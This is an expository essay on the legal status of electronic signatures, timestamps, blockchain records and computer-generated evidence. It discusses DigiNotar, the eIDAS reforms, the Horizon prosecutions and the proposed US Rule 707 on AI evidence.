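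An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and made the first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that their list was incomplete. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed the danger was over. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, puts this failure first among its concerns.

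DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. In August somebody used it to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of users in Iran, possibly including their emails and passwords. DigiNotar's server received requests to check the certificate's validity from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them Iranian. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a browser warning about the certificate on a Google forum, 40 days after DigiNotar had discovered the break-in. Under eIDAS, the company would have had to report a breach this serious within 24 hours.

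The false website certificates did not directly affect anyone's signature, but the intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, including the one that issued qualified certificates. DigiNotar kept most of its logs on those servers, and investigators found that someone had tampered with them, so a log with no sign of misuse could not rule it out. The server for qualified certificates also contained serial numbers that did not match DigiNotar's records. The software may have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in its key.

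OPTA, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, supervised DigiNotar's qualified certificates but not its website certificates. It ended DigiNotar's registration at noon on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt six days later. The bankruptcy trustee objected that nobody had found a forged qualified certificate, and that the company's audits had not criticised how its servers were arranged. OPTA's *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012) rejected both arguments. OPTA did not need proof of a forgery, because nobody could rule one out after the break-in.

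DigiNotar's auditor had used a particular European technical standard, and Dutch rules presumed that a provider meeting that standard also met most of the legal requirements. OPTA held that the facts had rebutted this presumption of conformity. A single login with a weak password gave access to all the certificate servers, and investigators had found no anti-virus software on them. OPTA added that an auditor's failure to criticise a weakness does not show that the weakness meets the standard.

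Revoking the certificates was harder than ending the registration, because notaries and bailiffs needed them to file deeds electronically with the land registry. OPTA's *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011) gave DigiNotar at most two weeks to revoke them and inform the holders. The notaries' and bailiffs' professional bodies asked a court in The Hague to let their members keep the old certificates until they had new ones. The court refused on 27 September, and the revocation took effect at noon the next day.

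The justice minister told parliament that the notaries could make legally valid qualified signatures only until noon (Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie, *Brief van de minister van Veiligheid en Justitie*, 2011). Their keys still worked after that, and the land registry kept using the signatures as a technical check on where a file came from and whether it had changed, but they no longer had the legal status of qualified signatures. The registry held each electronic filing for 24 hours so that the notary could withdraw it, and put a warning on the entry. For a few weeks, it also asked each notary's office to print a daily list of its filings, sign the list by hand and post it.

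The minister did not expressly say what happened to deeds signed before the revocation, but his account implies that they remained valid. eIDAS is clearer. Article 32 requires the certificate for a qualified signature to have been valid when the person signed, so a later revocation does not undo the signature. Someone may still have to prove that the signature was made before the revocation.

### Weak keys in Estonian identity cards

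The Estonian failure of 2017 came from a flaw in a chip, not a break-in at a provider. Researchers discovered that a widely used Infineon chip chose the prime numbers for its RSA keys in a recognisable pattern. An attacker who knew the pattern could work out a private key from the public key at a realistic cost. The chip was in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to make qualified signatures. In early November the government suspended the affected certificates, and cardholders had to get new keys before they could sign again.

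eIDAS lets countries provide for suspending certificates, which is milder than revoking them because a suspended certificate is invalid only during the suspension. Signatures from before November 2017 would therefore pass the test of whether the certificate was valid when they were made.

The device requirement raises a harder problem. A qualified device must give "reasonable assurance" that nobody can derive the private key. An opponent could argue that the Estonian cards never gave that assurance, so even the old signatures were never qualified. The cardholder could answer that the card had passed certification and that the assurance was reasonable by the standards of the day. eIDAS does not settle the point. A court would be tempted to side with the cardholder, because the alternative would cast doubt on years of contracts. Under *V.B. Trade*, however, the opponent may still raise the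 issue wherever national law would allow a similar challenge to a handwritten signature.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) amended eIDAS with effect from 20 May 2024. Several changes make supervision stricter than it was under the 2014 text.

| Matter | 2014 text | Since the 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| A provider does not fix a failing | The supervisor may withdraw its status | The supervisor must do so if the failing is serious enough |
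| Fines | Countries set "effective" penalties | The maximum must be at least €5 million or, for a company, 1 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher |
| Audits | Cover the eIDAS requirements | Also cover EU cybersecurity rules, and the supervisor may attend |
| Certified signing devices | No time limit on certification | Certification lasts at most five years, with a check for vulnerabilities every two |

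The check every two years means that a device's certificate lapses if the maker finds a vulnerability and fails to repair it. The check might not have found the Estonian flaw, which the original certification had missed.

The revision also created new qualified services. Data in a qualified electronic archive has a presumption of integrity and origin for as long as the provider preserves it. Qualified ledgers have a separate presumption. A qualified attestation of attributes, such as an electronic diploma, has the same legal effect as the paper version.

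Browser makers now have less freedom to reject certificates than they had in the DigiNotar case, which could affect the response to a similar breach. In 2011 most of them had stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates by about 3 September, well before OPTA ended the company's registration. Browsers must now recognise qualified website certificates. Their makers may still take precautions if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must report these to the authorities. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. This protects honest providers from arbitrary exclusion, but it gives the final decision to the supervisor, which acted more slowly than the browser makers in the DigiNotar case.

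The best-known part of the revision is the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that will hold identity data and attestations and let its owner make qualified signatures. Each Member State must offer one within 24 months after certain detailed rules take effect. The Commission published these rules on 4 December 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. If they took effect after the usual 20 days, the deadline is 24 December 2026, so Member States were not yet required to offer a wallet in early December.

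The stricter rules for providers were further along. The Commission missed its 21 May 2025 deadline for some of the technical rules on trust services and adopted several that July. By 21 May 2026, existing providers had to prove that they met the new requirements for checking identity, and firms managing customers' keys remotely needed a separate qualified status. Signing devices approved under the 1999 directive remain qualified until May 2027.

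### Low use, cost and dependence on audits

The EU revised eIDAS partly to address limited adoption, fragmented national identity schemes and too little use by private firms, according to the tax news site VATupdate (2026). Critics can cite these shortcomings, but they mostly concern electronic identity, so they are weaker evidence of problems with signatures and seals. Member States must now collect statistics on wallets, complaints and security incidents, but not on how many qualified signatures people make, so better figures on signatures may not arrive soon.

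A provider pays for regular audits, any extra audits the supervisor orders, insurance, trained staff and long-term records. Customers presumably cover these costs in the end, but many have little reason to pay for a supervised service, because a court must also consider an ordinary electronic signature and most business partners never go to court. Utah's licensed authorities had the same difficulty. Unlike Utah's Act, however, eIDAS gives some legal protection to people who use cheaper signatures, and providers of the more expensive kind can stay in business through transactions for which national law requires it, such as Bulgarian tax notices.

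The more serious objection is that the system depends on audits. A seal's legal effect depends on the provider's status, which depends largely on an assessor whom the provider pays, just as Utah's authorities and American merchants paid theirs. Supervisors can order their own audits and now attend those the provider arranges, which should make a lenient assessor easier to notice. But an audit every 24 months is a poor way to catch an intruder. The intruder at DigiNotar was active for about five weeks. A routine automated test finally exposed the false certificates by comparing the certificates issued with the company's office records. The test had been out of order, and it detected the problem on the day somebody repaired it.

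## Timestamps, hash values and ledgers as evidence of date and integrity

An intruder took control of DigiNotar's keys, but a provider could also sign a false date on purpose. In their 1991 paper *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta looked for a way to date a file without trusting whoever keeps the records.

### A date the record-keeper cannot change

Suppose Ines designs a pump and wants to be able to prove in ten years that she had the design today. She could send the file to a dating service, which notes the date and keeps a copy. But the service might read the design, lose it, or take a bribe from a rival to file his design under an earlier date. If she sends only the file's hash value, the service can't read the design. If the service signs the hash value together with the date and returns the result to her, it doesn't have to store anything. But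 it could still take a bribe to sign a false date.

Haber and Stornetta's main answer was to make each certificate depend on the one before it. In simplified form, the service computes for its nth client

L<sub>n</sub> = H(L<sub>n−1</sub>, h<sub>n</sub>, t<sub>n</sub>)

where H is the hash function, L<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous client's link, h<sub>n</sub> is the hash value of the new file and t<sub>n</sub> is the time. Suppose Ines is client number 500. If the service later tries to slip the rival's pump in between clients 499 and 500, link 500 changes, and so does every link after it. The new links no longer match the certificates that Ines and the later clients already hold.

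A dishonest service could still invent a second chain with imaginary clients. To rule this out, it must periodically publish a link from its chain somewhere it can't retract it. Surety has done this since 1995 by printing hash values in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To insert a document before the last printed value, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the scheme's security depends on the hash function and on "the reliable availability of certain hash values", so somebody still has to keep the newspaper.

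A timestamp shows only that a file is at least as old as the stamp. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that proving the opposite, that a file is no older than a certain moment, requires it to report something nobody could have predicted. Take a caretaker who must check the fire doors every day in June. He could fill in all thirty forms on the first of the month and have one stamped each day, and every stamp would be accurate. The forms would need to include, say, a random number that the fire authority publishes each morning. (He could still copy down the number without looking at the doors.)

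### Eight records and three hash values

Newspaper space is expensive, so Bayer, Haber and Stornetta used a structure that lets one printed value cover many files. It is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose a firm has eight records, R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>8</sub>, and hashes each of them to get h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>8</sub>. It then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

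- a = H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), b = H(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>), c = H(h<sub>5</sub>, h<sub>6</sub>), d = H(h<sub>7</sub>, h<sub>8</sub>)
- e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)
- root = H(e, f)

The firm publishes only the root. To prove later that R<sub>3</sub> was one of the eight, it hands over R<sub>3</sub> and the hash values h<sub>4</sub>, a and f. The person checking hashes R<sub>3</sub> to get h<sub>3</sub>, combines h<sub>3</sub> with h<sub>4</sub> to get b, combines a with b to get e, and combines e with f. If the result equals the published root, R<sub>3</sub> was in the tree.

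The checker never sees the other seven records and cannot learn anything useful from their hash values unless the contents are easy to guess. A firm can prevent guessing by adding a random number to each record before hashing it. Each doubling of the tree adds one hash value to the proof, so the proof for a tree of about a million records needs only 20 hash values, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

In 1994 the people preparing the commercial service planned to complete a tree more than once a minute. They knew of no court that had tested the method but intended to seek legal acceptance, according to messages that May (1994) forwarded to a mailing list. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin cites Haber and Stornetta. Bitcoin's blockchain is also a chain of linked hashes, and because thousands of computers hold copies, it can serve as the public record in place of the newspaper. Its timestamps are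 imprecise because the software accepts times up to about two hours ahead, but this rarely matters in a dispute about who designed something first.

### The signed token

Many commercial services simply sign the date and ask to be trusted. They generally use a format that engineers know as RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out. It works as follows:

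1. Ines's software sends the timestamping authority the hash value of her file, the name of the hash function and a large random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs everything and returns it as a token.
3. Her software checks the signature, the hash value and the random number, which shows that the token is a fresh reply and not an old one that somebody has replayed.

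The protocol forbids the authority from identifying the client in the token. A rival who steals Ines's file can therefore get an equally valid token for it, though with a later date.

Anyone who relies on a timestamp token has to trust the timestamping authority's clock, key and honesty, which Haber and Stornetta wanted to avoid. Someone who stole the authority's key could sign tokens for any past date. Archives that must keep records for decades add a new timestamp before the old key or hash function becomes too weak.

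### What EU courts presume about dates and ledgers

EU law deals with the problem by supervising the authority, as it does for other qualified trust services. Under Article 41 of eIDAS, a court presumes that the date and time in a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data has not changed since. Only the non-discrimination rule protects other timestamps, so the party relying on one has to persuade the judge that the date is right.

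*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* sets standards for qualified timestamps. An authority that issues them must keep its signing key in a certified device, use approved hash functions, scan its network for weaknesses every quarter and commission a simulated attack every year. Supervisors presume that an authority following these standards meets the corresponding legal requirements, but an authority may also prove compliance in other ways.

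The 2024 revision of eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers, a category that covers some blockchains. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) lists four conditions. One or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, and the ledger must establish where each record came from, put the records in a unique order, and make any later change immediately detectable. If a ledger meets these conditions, a court presumes that its records are intact and in the right sequence.

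An earlier draft also included a presumption that the ledger's dates and times were accurate, as 2023 slides by the Italian company Bit4id show, but the final text leaves this out. If Ines's design is record 40 and her rival's is record 41, a court presumes that she recorded hers first, but not that she did so on 3 March. For a presumption about the date, she also needs a qualified timestamp.

The first condition excludes Bitcoin, because nobody manages it. A design recorded on Bitcoin's blockchain therefore benefits from neither presumption, even though its date may be harder to falsify than one from a supervised authority with a single key. Before the ledger rules existed, Sorge and Leicht (2022) argued that qualified timestamps offer more legal certainty than blockchains, and this is still true of Bitcoin. The detailed standards for qualified ledgers date only from December 2025 (preamble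 reproduced in Europalov, *eIDAS-forordningen*, 2025), so courts have had little time to apply the new presumption.

### A certificate in place of a witness

American federal courts have no comparable presumption about dates. Federal Rules 902(13) and 902(14), which cover written certificates, only make it cheaper to show that electronic evidence is authentic. The committee that proposed them had noticed that parties seldom genuinely disputed its authenticity. According to the law firm Proskauer, a party would often wait until its opponent had paid for an expert and then concede the point or leave the testimony unchallenged.

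Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Suppose an employer says that an engineer copied files to a USB stick, and offers the computer's automatic record of the connection. LexBlog explains that a technician can certify in writing how the operating system records such connections, why the result is accurate, and that the printout matches what the computer stored. Under the committee's note, which the Colorado Judicial Branch quotes, the certificate must contain enough information to authenticate the record if the technician gave the same information at trial. A certificate that says only "the system is reliable" should fail. The employer does not have to show that it kept the record in the ordinary course of business. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* identifies this as the main difference from the older rule for business records.

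Under Rule 902(14), an expert can copy the engineer's hard disk and certify that the hash values of the disk and the copy match. According to the committee's note, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2018), matching hash values are reliable proof of an exact copy. But they show only that the copy matches the disk at the time of copying. If the engineer had altered a file the week before, the copy would include the altered file and the hash values would still match. Detecting the change would require a hash value computed before the alteration, preferably one that the engineer could not replace.

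Both rules settle only authenticity. Whether a machine's conclusions are reliable enough for a jury is a separate question, which proposed Rule 707 addresses.

### The Chinese internet courts

China wrote hash values and blockchains into its evidence rules early on, after opening special courts for internet disputes. In a 2018 case in Hangzhou, a media company sued another firm for republishing an article on its website. The plaintiff had used an outside platform to capture the web page and its source code and to record the capture's hash value on a blockchain. The court considered whether the platform was reliable, checked that the hash values and times matched, and accepted the evidence. This account comes from *Blockchain and video* (2025), by the French law firm DDG.

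In September 2018 China's Supreme People's Court issued rules for the internet courts. The courts must accept electronic data as authentic if a party can prove its authenticity by means such as digital signatures, trusted timestamps, hash values or a blockchain. The rules do not make the use of any of these techniques sufficient proof by itself.

In a 2019 case about a photograph on a WeChat blog, the Beijing Internet Court compared the photographer's hash value with the one in its own blockchain, the "Balance Chain", and found that they matched. If the court's chain had received the hash value on the day of the capture, the match would be strong independent evidence that nobody had changed the file since. DDG's account suggests that the chain received it on the day the photographer filed the evidence, in which case the match shows only that nobody changed the file during the lawsuit.

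Rules on online litigation that took effect in August 2021 distinguish more carefully between data altered after it went onto a blockchain and data that was already false. If the data passes a technical check, a court may find that nobody has altered it since it went onto the chain, unless there is enough evidence to the contrary. If the opponent offers evidence or reasons to think that the data was already false by then, the court has to examine the point. In the Hangzhou case, for example, the defendant could have argued that the platform's software had captured a fake page, which a matching hash value would not have disproved.

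### Brokers' records and the SEC

Financial regulators wanted similar protection for records they might not inspect for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American brokers to keep their business messages and many other records. For 25 years, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 required brokers who kept these records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase.

In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A broker may now use ordinary storage if the system keeps a complete audit trail, including the time of every change or deletion and, where applicable, who made it. The SEC must be able to reconstruct the original record from the trail. This method makes changes visible, as a chain of hashes does, whereas the older one prevents them. The rule does not require hashes, however, and without them the trail's reliability may depend on the honesty of whoever administers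 the system.

A broker that uses either method has met its duty on how records are stored, but this creates no presumption that a record is true or that the archive is complete. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones and the firm had not kept the messages, which never entered its archive.

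### Two pairs of pyjamas in Marseille

The best-known European judgment on blockchain evidence concerns silk pyjamas sold by AZ Factory, a fashion house that the designer Alber Elbaz founded with the luxury group Richemont. The pyjamas came in two designs based on his drawings, "Love from Alber", with cartoon sketches, and "Hearts from Alber", with coloured hearts. Elbaz died in April 2021. On 5 May and 15 September that year, the company recorded hash values of the drawings on the Bitcoin blockchain through a French service, BlockchainyourIP.

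AZ Factory later found copies on a market stall near Antibes. The stallholder, when formally questioned, named the wholesaler Valeria Moda as his supplier. AZ Factory got permission to have evidence seized at the wholesaler's premises and sued for copyright infringement. On 20 March 2025 the Marseille court declared the record of the seizure void because of a procedural defect, but found infringement based on the other evidence. Valeria Moda had to pay €11,900 in damages, including €10,000 for moral harm, according to The Fashion Law's *AZ Factory Nabs Landmark Win in Blockchain-Backed Copyright Case* (2025).

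The timestamps were only part of AZ Factory's case.

| Disputed or required fact | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|
| The drawings existed in 2021 | Blockchain timestamps, with two bailiff's reports about them |
| AZ Factory owned the copyright | The same timestamps and reports, alongside proof that it used its registered EU trade mark |
| The designs were original | Elbaz's artistic choices, visible in the drawings |
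| Valeria Moda supplied copies | The stallholder's statement and a comparison of the clothes |

On ownership, the court held that the rights were "established by the two reports on the blockchain timestamp", as quoted by the lawyer Vanessa Bouchara in Option Droit & Affaires. The timestamps alone cannot justify that conclusion. A hash value on Bitcoin does not show who drew the picture, and Elbaz had died before the first timestamp. Any employee or copyist with the file could have recorded its hash that day. The conclusion is easier to defend on the evidence as a whole, because French courts generally presume, against an alleged infringer, that a company selling a work under its own name owns the copyright if no author claims it.

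Commentators read the judgment differently. DDG, which represented AZ Factory, writes that the court accepted the timestamps as "conclusive proof" that the designs came first. It points out that the court used the blockchain's dates rather than those of the bailiff's reports. That is a fair point about the date, but the court cited the reports as its evidence, so it did not have to decide whether a timestamp would be enough without a bailiff. Goodwin's *France Takes Pioneering Step in Recognizing Blockchain Time-Stamping as Proof of Authorship* (2025) is almost as enthusiastic, although Goodwin had no announced part in the case. *Journée d'actualisation du droit de l'internet* (Abaoubida, Ameur et al., 2026) summarises the judgment for a law conference in Montpellier without mentioning blockchain.

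Bouchara's more cautious reading is the most convincing. The judgment comes from a court of first instance and gives blockchain records no general legal status. French law leaves judges free to weigh such evidence, and parliament did not adopt a proposal to add blockchains to the relevant article of the Civil Code. The Marseille court therefore admitted the records and weighed them freely, without applying a legal presumption. Dreyfus' *Is blockchain a valid means of proof in intellectual property law* (2026) gives clients much the same advice and recommends adding a bailiff's report or a deposit with a trusted third party. Dreyfus also warns that a blockchain, like a signature, does not make false information true. If AZ Factory had written "drawn by Alber Elbaz in 2019" on a sketch before hashing it, the company would still have needed other evidence that he drew it that year.

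### Ten forecasts and 1,024 files

A genuine timestamp on a true record can still mislead if the owner has stamped other versions and does not disclose them. Suppose an adviser claims to have predicted, ten months in a row, whether the stock market would rise or fall. She produces a file with all ten predictions and a qualified timestamp from before the first month. A court in the EU would presume, correctly, that the date was accurate and the file unchanged, even if she had also stamped files with different predictions.

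But ten predictions of "up" or "down" allow only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. A simple program can write each one to a separate file and put them all in a Merkle tree in less than a second. The adviser buys one timestamp for the root, waits ten months, and shows her client the correct file with the ten hash values that prove it was in the tree. A single file of random guesses would have had one chance in 1,024 of being entirely right. Because she stamped every combination, she was certain to have a correct file whether or not she knew anything about the market, so the file is not evidence of her skill.

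The client is unlikely to notice. Ten hash values suggest a tree with room for about 1,024 records, but a tree that large is normal because commercial services combine files from many customers. She could also buy a separate token for each file, and the tokens would not name her. In a lawsuit, the client could ask the court to order her to disclose her other files, or look for the timestamping service's invoices. Outside court, he would have to rely on what she told him.

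One remedy is to allow each person a single numbered series. If the adviser had to send every forecast to a public register under her own name, her clients could count them. The register would have to check identities, because she might register again under a friend's name.

Test results are harder to protect than forecasts, because the firm knows the result before it timestamps it. A manufacturer can test a smoke alarm twenty times and timestamp only the best report, without leaving a gap in any series. To prevent this, it would have to register each test before starting it. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing to publish new clinical trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. A company can still abandon a registered trial and publish nothing, but the entry stays in the register, so anyone can ask what happened to it.

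## When courts may rely on a computer's output

A court has to decide whether a computer's output is authentic, meaning that it is the record the machine produced, and whether it is reliable, meaning that its content is correct. Signatures, hash values and timestamps help only with authenticity, because they can be applied just as well to a wrong result. Similarly, registering every smoke-alarm test in advance would stop a manufacturer from hiding its bad results, but it would not correct a test rig that measures smoke badly.

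English criminal courts once required proof that a computer had worked properly. They now presume that it did, and the Post Office cases showed that this presumption can contribute to wrongful convictions. American federal courts have no such general presumption, but their rules have a gap that a committee of judges and lawyers has been trying to close since 2023.

### Section 69 and the store detective

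Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a document produced by a computer could be used as evidence of a fact stated in it only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the document. A certificate from someone responsible for running the computer was normally enough.

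The House of Lords, then the highest court, made this requirement easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard*, a woman accused of shoplifting said she had paid and thrown away the receipt. A store detective had searched the day's till rolls, found no matching sale, and testified that there had been no trouble with the store's central computer. The detective didn't understand how the computer worked, but the court held that her evidence was sufficient and that an expert would very rarely be necessary. In a later case, the court accepted the alcohol reading from a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong, because the clock had no effect on the reading.

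In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in data entry, which the section did not address. A party that had received a printout from another firm also had no way to certify that firm's computer. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000.

The courts then fell back on an old common-law presumption, which judges had applied to speedometers and traffic lights, that mechanical instruments are in working order unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption is rebuttable and, in theory, fairly weak. The defence only has to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the machine was reliable. But while a driver can see that a traffic light is stuck on red, a fault in a large accounting program may appear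 only after a rare combination of keystrokes, and the records that would reveal it usually belong to the party relying on the program.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Starting in 1999, Fujitsu ran the Horizon accounting system for the Post Office in thousands of branches. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often brought a private prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

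Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet. At her trial in October 2010, the prosecution alleged that she had stolen about £74,000. Her expert could suggest ways that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, might have failed, but he did not have the records to show that it had. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that had put errors into the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

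In December 2019, in a civil claim by about 550 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He called the original version, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had a significant number of defects, while the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

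Horizon therefore had problems of both kinds. If each branch had signed its transactions with a key that Fujitsu could not use, the secret changes might have been detectable, but the bugs would not have been, because the branch's own equipment would have signed the wrong figures. Fujitsu protected its archive of transactions with checksums, which serve the same purpose as hash values. Its staff told courts in standard witness statements that these guaranteed the integrity of the data, but even a perfect archive would have preserved the errors caused by the bugs.

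The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that in prosecutions that depended on Horizon, the Post Office had failed to investigate the system's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

The presumption was probably only part of the cause of the subpostmasters' convictions. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting under the threat of a theft charge, so no jury considered whether the computer was right. The Post Office also broke disclosure duties that applied regardless of the presumption. It is also unclear whether keeping section 69 would have prevented any of the convictions. For years after its repeal, Fujitsu employees kept signing statements that closely followed its wording, declaring that the system had been operating properly. After *Shephard*, a court might well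 have accepted them.

The presumption let the prosecution assume that a computer was working and left the defence to find any fault. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, including Stephen Mason, proposed reversing this order. A party relying on a computer would first disclose its known errors, its change records and any audits. If these were missing or revealed a problem, that party would have to prove that the problem had not affected the evidence. This would require much more than section 69 did, because it is harder to produce a list of known bugs as a formality than to sign a certificate.

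The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It wanted to deal with systems like Horizon without requiring fresh proof for routine material such as text messages and breath tests, so a key question was how to distinguish the two kinds of evidence. At the end of 2025 the presumption was still in force.

### The button-presser in an American court

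American federal courts handle a computer's output mainly under two rules. The easier one to satisfy, Rule 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate an item by showing that the process behind it "produces an accurate result". The rule is less strict than this wording suggests, because it is only one way to meet the low standard for authentication.

Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is more demanding. Before admitting an expert's opinion, the judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. If the expert used a computer program to reach the opinion, the judge must scrutinize the program in the same way.

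Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies about a computer's output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial-recognition match offered by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

A facial-recognition program that wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons is excellent for checking whether the person at an office door is the one on the pass. But if a detective uses it to compare a burglar's photograph with a database of a million faces, it will match about ten innocent people on average. The detective can truthfully testify that the program reported a match, and a technician can certify under Rule 902(13) that the printout is genuine, without either of them telling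 the jury about the other nine or so matches.

### What Rule 707 would require

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 as a remedy. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) presented it in August 2025 for comment by 16 February 2026. The rule would have applied the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony.

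The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" far too broad. At its meeting on 7 May 2026 the committee therefore favoured a redraft, which covers only "artificial intelligence" and differs from the published text in several other ways:

- it writes out the four tests instead of referring to Rule 702;
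- it ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances other proof will do, such as convincing validation tests;
- it requires the party to give reasonable notice, so that the other side can prepare a response;
- it exempts facts that a court may accept without proof, for which the committee's reporter gave the example of distances from Google Maps.

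The draft explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider. The system's training data should represent the people involved in the case, and somebody should have validated the system in similar circumstances. These checks would reveal the problem with the door-entry program in the burglary case. The judge would also consider what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the result, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer, unless an expert can describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

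The note also addresses the confusion between authenticity and reliability. Neither a certificate under Rule 902(13) nor compliance with Rule 901(b)(9) makes an AI system's conclusion admissible.

Narrowing the rule to artificial intelligence would probably exclude programs like Horizon, which was behind the best-documented failure of computer evidence in any English-speaking country. The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Horizon added up sales and cash.

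### For and against the rule

The strongest reason for adopting Rule 707 is that a party can now avoid Rule 702's test for expert testimony by offering a program's output without an expert witness. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule on this ground. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, said at the May meeting that a judge could already admit a program's analysis through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

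Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said such evidence was already appearing in her colleagues' cases. She distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool for examining phones. A straight copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if software then searches the copy for patterns and infers who the important contacts are, she thought the court should test it as it would test an analyst who did the same work.

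The Justice Department opposes Rule 707 altogether. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that AI evidence offered without an expert had not yet become a problem in court. She argued that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Many tools that courts routinely accept combine AI with other technology, so under the rule prosecutors might have to defend familiar evidence again. She thought the exemption for accepted facts would not help much because judges would apply it subjectively.

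Her point about familiar tools is good, and no definition of AI is likely to remove the difficulty she raises entirely. The claim that the problem has not materialised is less convincing, given Owens's account. A defendant with no right to an explanation of the software may also not realise there is anything to challenge, as happened to many subpostmasters. Much of this evidence appears in prosecutions that the department brings, so the department would pay a large share of the cost of proving it reliable.

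Other opponents think the rule would admit too much evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the published text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that sets out how to proceed without an expert could have that effect. But as Roth observes, parties can already do so, and they face fewer questions than they would under the rule. The redraft's preference for an expert reduces the danger further.

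Before a January hearing, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) circulated testimony urging it to write separate standards for machines, because Rule 702 is worded for human experts. The committee's reporter objected that an expert who relied on a program would then have to satisfy two sets of standards for one opinion.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), nothing squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. A witness generally cannot repeat what another person said out of court, and Bellin would extend this rule to AI output, with exceptions for the more trustworthy kinds. The committee had set hearsay aside because the usual remedy, cross-examination, is impossible with a program.

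Bellin's proposal works well for the chatbot. It looks weaker for routine business systems if the existing exceptions still apply. One of them admits records that a business regularly keeps unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy, which would put the opponent in much the same position as Seema Misra.

### Deepfakes and the October meeting

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c) to deal with fabricated recordings. A party who says a video is a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the video would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

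| Rule | What it tests | What the party offering the evidence must do |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9), in force | Authenticity | Give a reasonable jury enough to find that the item is genuine |
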